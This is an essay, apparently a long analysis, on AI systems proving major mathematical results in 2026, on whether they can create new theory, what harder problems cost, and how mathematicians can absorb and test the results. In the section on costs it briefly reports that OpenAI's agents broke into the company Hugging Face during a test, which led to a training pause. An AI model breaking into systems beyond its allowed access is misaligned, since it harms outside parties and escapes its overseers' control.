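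The need to construct a theory therefore does not seem to have stopped AI. But it built on the work of Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the main techniques in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He sees nothing comparable to build on for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

A partial result could test Witten's view before anyone solves the whole problem. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that, on a coarse grid, the gap stays above a fixed size however large the box becomes, but they lacked a proof for fine grids. If AI finds one, it will have made progress on the part that Witten sees no way to approach.

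### Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer

The difficulty in the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is also to produce objects that a theory predicts. The Hodge conjecture predicts that certain features of a shape come from smaller shapes inside it. Solomon Lefschetz proved this in the 1920s for features that would come from shapes with one dimension fewer than the whole, which is enough to prove the conjecture for all shapes of up to three complex dimensions. In four or more dimensions, mathematicians had proved only special cases before 2026 and had no general way to find the smaller shapes.

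The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1. One solution is (0, 1), and a standard construction turns it into (1/4, 9/8) and then into infinitely many others. The conjecture predicts how many independent starting solutions an equation has from the behaviour of an L-function at s = 1. The number should be 0 if the function is not zero there, 1 if it has a simple zero, and so on. Work by Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin in the 1980s led to a proof for the cases where the predicted number is 0 or 1. When it is 2 or more, nobody had a general way to construct the solutions.

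### Can AI create new theory?

Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, though he also allowed for a new connection between distant areas. A proof appeared eight months later, but experts still could not tell which of the two it contains. *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Alpöge as writing that the argument involves "an astounding amount of mathematics", but much of that could be existing mathematics.

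Most of the other proofs combined existing ideas. The unit distance disproof used existing number theory, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The Navier–Stokes proof built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers, and the Yang–Mills construction built on Balaban's techniques. Number theorists recognized the ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. Models have done well by recombining known ideas, but this approach could stop producing results once they have tried the combinations that work.

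The best counterexample is probably the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture is about equations for differences, such as a − b = 1, b − c = 1 and c − a = 2, where only remainders after division by 3 count. The left sides add up to 0 but the right sides add up to 4, which leaves remainder 1, so at most two of the three equations can hold. The conjecture is that, with a sufficiently large prime in place of 3, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations in a large system is as hard as 3-SAT, even when 99% of them can hold at once.

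Attempts to prove the conjecture represent each value by a long table of entries, called a code, so that comparing a few entries exposes inconsistent choices. Earlier attempts using two standard codes had made only partial progress. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the AI proof for weeks. According to Aaronson, her husband, she thinks its main innovation is a new code she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". So a model can invent an object that specialists had failed to find, at least when a known problem specifies what the object has to do.

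Inventing a theory may be different from solving an open problem, because nobody specifies in advance what the theory is for. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao's essay on what mathematicians should value, follows a result from its proof to the textbooks. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that this leaves out an earlier step. Before Turing could prove anything in his 1936 paper, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object, an idea he would not have found on any list of open problems.

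*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment", and that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. A long proof without those concepts may be correct but of little use for the next problem.

Some measurements support this. If a proof uses a 100-line lemma ten times, stating the lemma once and citing it takes about 110 lines, while writing it out each time takes 1,000. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that write out every lemma at each use, and measured how much of the available saving the proofs achieved. Human proofs in Mathlib achieved 73% of it, and AI proofs achieved 31%. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the gap was smaller, at 86% against 55%.

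This does not show that models can't find good concepts. Mathlib's contributors polish their proofs so that others can reuse them, whereas many AI proofs are first versions that only had to pass a checker. McBurnett notes that when Luke Sernau and his colleagues had Claude rewrite the Riemann proof, even the more readable of their two versions was about 58 times shorter than the original.

If AI can create theory, definitions that first appeared in its proofs should start turning up in work on unrelated problems. That would be better evidence than the length of the proofs. Axiom Math extended the Riemann method to other zeta functions within ten days, but those are closely related to the original problem. If, five years from now, mathematicians still use only concepts that predate AI's proofs, the argument that AI can't create new theory will look much stronger.

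### What harder problems cost

Even a model capable of finding the right ideas may need too many attempts to do so. *Mathematics in the age of AI* reports that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems in the June batch of First Proof, the test with research lemmas, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. OpenAI put the customer price of an effort like its Navier–Stokes run at $15 million. That is about 43,000 times the $350 per problem for ProofCouncil, the most successful system in that batch. If the next step up in difficulty multiplied the price by the same factor, one theorem would cost about $640 billion.

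Progress could stall if solving slightly harder problems takes a much larger budget. If a model finds each necessary idea once in 100 tries and can check only the finished proof, increasing its budget a hundredfold lets it solve only problems that require one more idea than before.

But the price depends on more than how famous or hard a problem is. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt, and one mathematician, Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 41 days working with Claude. Neither company has published enough to compare the costs, and Alpöge may have saved a great deal of computing by choosing the approach himself. The Navier–Stokes cost also included groups of agents that tried to prove the opposite.

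Better models can help far more than a bigger budget can, because they find each necessary idea more often. Prices for the same work can also fall quickly. In early September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The cost may have fallen by less than this nearly ninefold speedup suggests, since Anthropic may have run more agents.

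Training could stop for reasons other than cost. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. Neither pause visibly slowed progress in mathematics. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on 28 August, ten days after it announced the earlier pause, and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came in October. A pause of several years could slow progress, but that would be a deliberate halt rather than a plateau.

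Outsiders would need to know the cost of every serious attempt, including the failures, to tell whether progress had stalled for lack of money or lack of ability. If larger budgets still led to solutions to harder problems but nobody wanted to pay, money would be the limit. Ability would be the limit if AI systems still couldn't solve harder problems with ten or a hundred times the computing power.

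### Can people absorb the results?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao thinks that mathematicians have been pursuing the wrong goal, which is to solve as many open problems as possible. Optimizing for that alone produces many false proofs, so people have to verify them. Verified proofs may be incomprehensible, so someone has to explain them. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it in their own work. In the last stage, which Tao considers the most valuable, the result becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the original.

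When proofs were scarce, someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, explained it to colleagues and taught it to students. AI can now produce proofs without doing the rest. Tao expects proofs to pile up at every later stage, because each stage depends on a limited number of experts. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and teaching.

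He also suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete until a human can properly explain it, even if Lean has accepted it. By that rule, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it.

Even well-written AI proofs could be hard to follow. When human authors find a step difficult, they often slow down, apologize or add an extra lemma, so readers know where to concentrate. AI can make hard steps look as smooth as easy ones. AI proofs may also have an unfamiliar structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cite for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Citations in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs, and AI and human proofs differed more often where proofs were more complex.

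The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. A mathematician who reads an ordinary proof can see for herself why the theorem is true. An unintelligible formal proof does not let her do this, so De Toffoli and Duede do not count it as a proof in the full sense.

A proof checked in Lean can convince mathematicians that a result is true without explaining why, and that is a real loss. Proofs used to do both, Hindustan Times explains, because nobody could check one without following the reasoning. James Maynard told the New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, before anyone could tell him how it worked.

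Mathematicians have long relied on theorems they could not check for themselves. Quanta Magazine notes that no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom Math formalized it in November and reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, used a Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believes it because it has a Lean certificate and other experts have understood it.

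De Toffoli and Duede could answer that in these cases some expert understood each part. That is a reason to keep working on the Riemann proof, but the result is still useful. Number theorists can already use every theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", whether or not they call the Lean file a proof.

People also understand AI proofs sooner than pessimists might expect, often with AI's help. Moshkovitz worked through the Unique Games proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and was giving talks on it less than four weeks after OpenAI released it. Four researchers had written an explanation of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof by the time Aaronson announced it on his blog. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, according to McBurnett. They found 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument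 depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

These were famous cases, and experts dropped other work for them. If each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release took four specialists three weeks, the total would be around 90 years of full-time work. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the results need less effort than the Unique Games proof. A thousand mathematicians could do that much work in about a month, but they could not do it every month. Aaronson writes that he is "wondering when if ever we'll have time to digest it all".

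Companies have started to pay attention to this. OpenAI formed groups of experts to explain its October results in computer science and physics, and said the experts would get the credit for their write-ups, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A panel of mathematicians had advised against choosing reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some people access before others.

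A backlog of unexplained proofs could also slow AI down. Tao points out that models learned from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up. If that work falls behind, future models may have worse material to learn from. However, a model can use a formal theorem that no human has explained. When OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes, they had access to the new Euler proof within days of its discovery. It remains to be seen whether AI can continue this way for many steps, with each major result depending on earlier ones that nobody has explained. If AI makes progress only where people have first cleaned up the theory, the pace of that work will limit AI as well as mathematicians.

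### Which questions are worth asking?

Lean can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether it matters. In Live Science, Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, gives the example of a program that proves that squaring any even number gives a multiple of four, then that squaring any multiple of three gives a multiple of nine, and so on forever. Every theorem would be true and new to the program, but people would learn nothing from them after the first few.

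Training on checkable answers does not obviously help a model choose what to prove. The reward depends on whether the model proves a statement that people chose. People also chose the problems in the main successes of 2026, from Erdős's list to the Millennium problems. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, makes a similar point about Yang–Mills in Head Topics. The model had a fixed target, an existing strategy and a way to check each line, but none of these helps someone decide which principles a new theory should start from.

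However, a model that proves a long theorem also has to choose its own smaller questions. It must decide which lemmas to try, and it gets a signal about those choices because a good lemma makes the proof possible. This may carry over to larger questions, though no theorem at the end tells the model whether a whole research programme was worth starting. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, expect AI to help people ask new questions by enlarging the space of possible ones. (Etingof has also worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July.)

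Mathematicians could test this without agreeing on what makes a question good. They could mix conjectures by models with conjectures by specialists, hide who wrote each one, and ask other specialists which they would spend a year on. Their choices would give an early indication. A stronger test would be to check some years later which conjectures had led to work on other problems. If the models' conjectures did as well as the specialists', the argument that AI needs people to choose its questions would be very weak.

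### Tests that would reveal a plateau

A stall would be hard to see in the headlines, because AI companies could keep announcing hundreds of results a month while the hardest problem their models could solve stayed the same. Testing models on a fixed list of open problems with a fixed budget avoids this problem. Epoch AI's test has 68 Erdős problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two.

A low score from the next model would be weak evidence that progress had stalled. If that model were twice as likely as Astra to solve each problem, it would solve four on average, but it would still have a 23% chance of solving two or fewer, assuming the problems are independent. A model five times as likely as Astra to solve each problem would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of scoring that low. The test can therefore detect a large improvement in one round, but distinguishing slow progress from none would require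 testing several models over two or three years. Testers would also have to rerun older models on any new problems, because replacing solved problems with harder ones would by itself lower the scores.

The results should also be sorted by whether they show that something exists or rule it out. The unit distance disproof, the Navier–Stokes blowup and the new 3-SAT algorithm all show that something exists. The Riemann proof rules out any nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every fast program for 3-SAT. AI could keep finding algorithms and counterexamples for years after it had stopped making progress on proofs that rule something out, and a single total of results would not show the difference.
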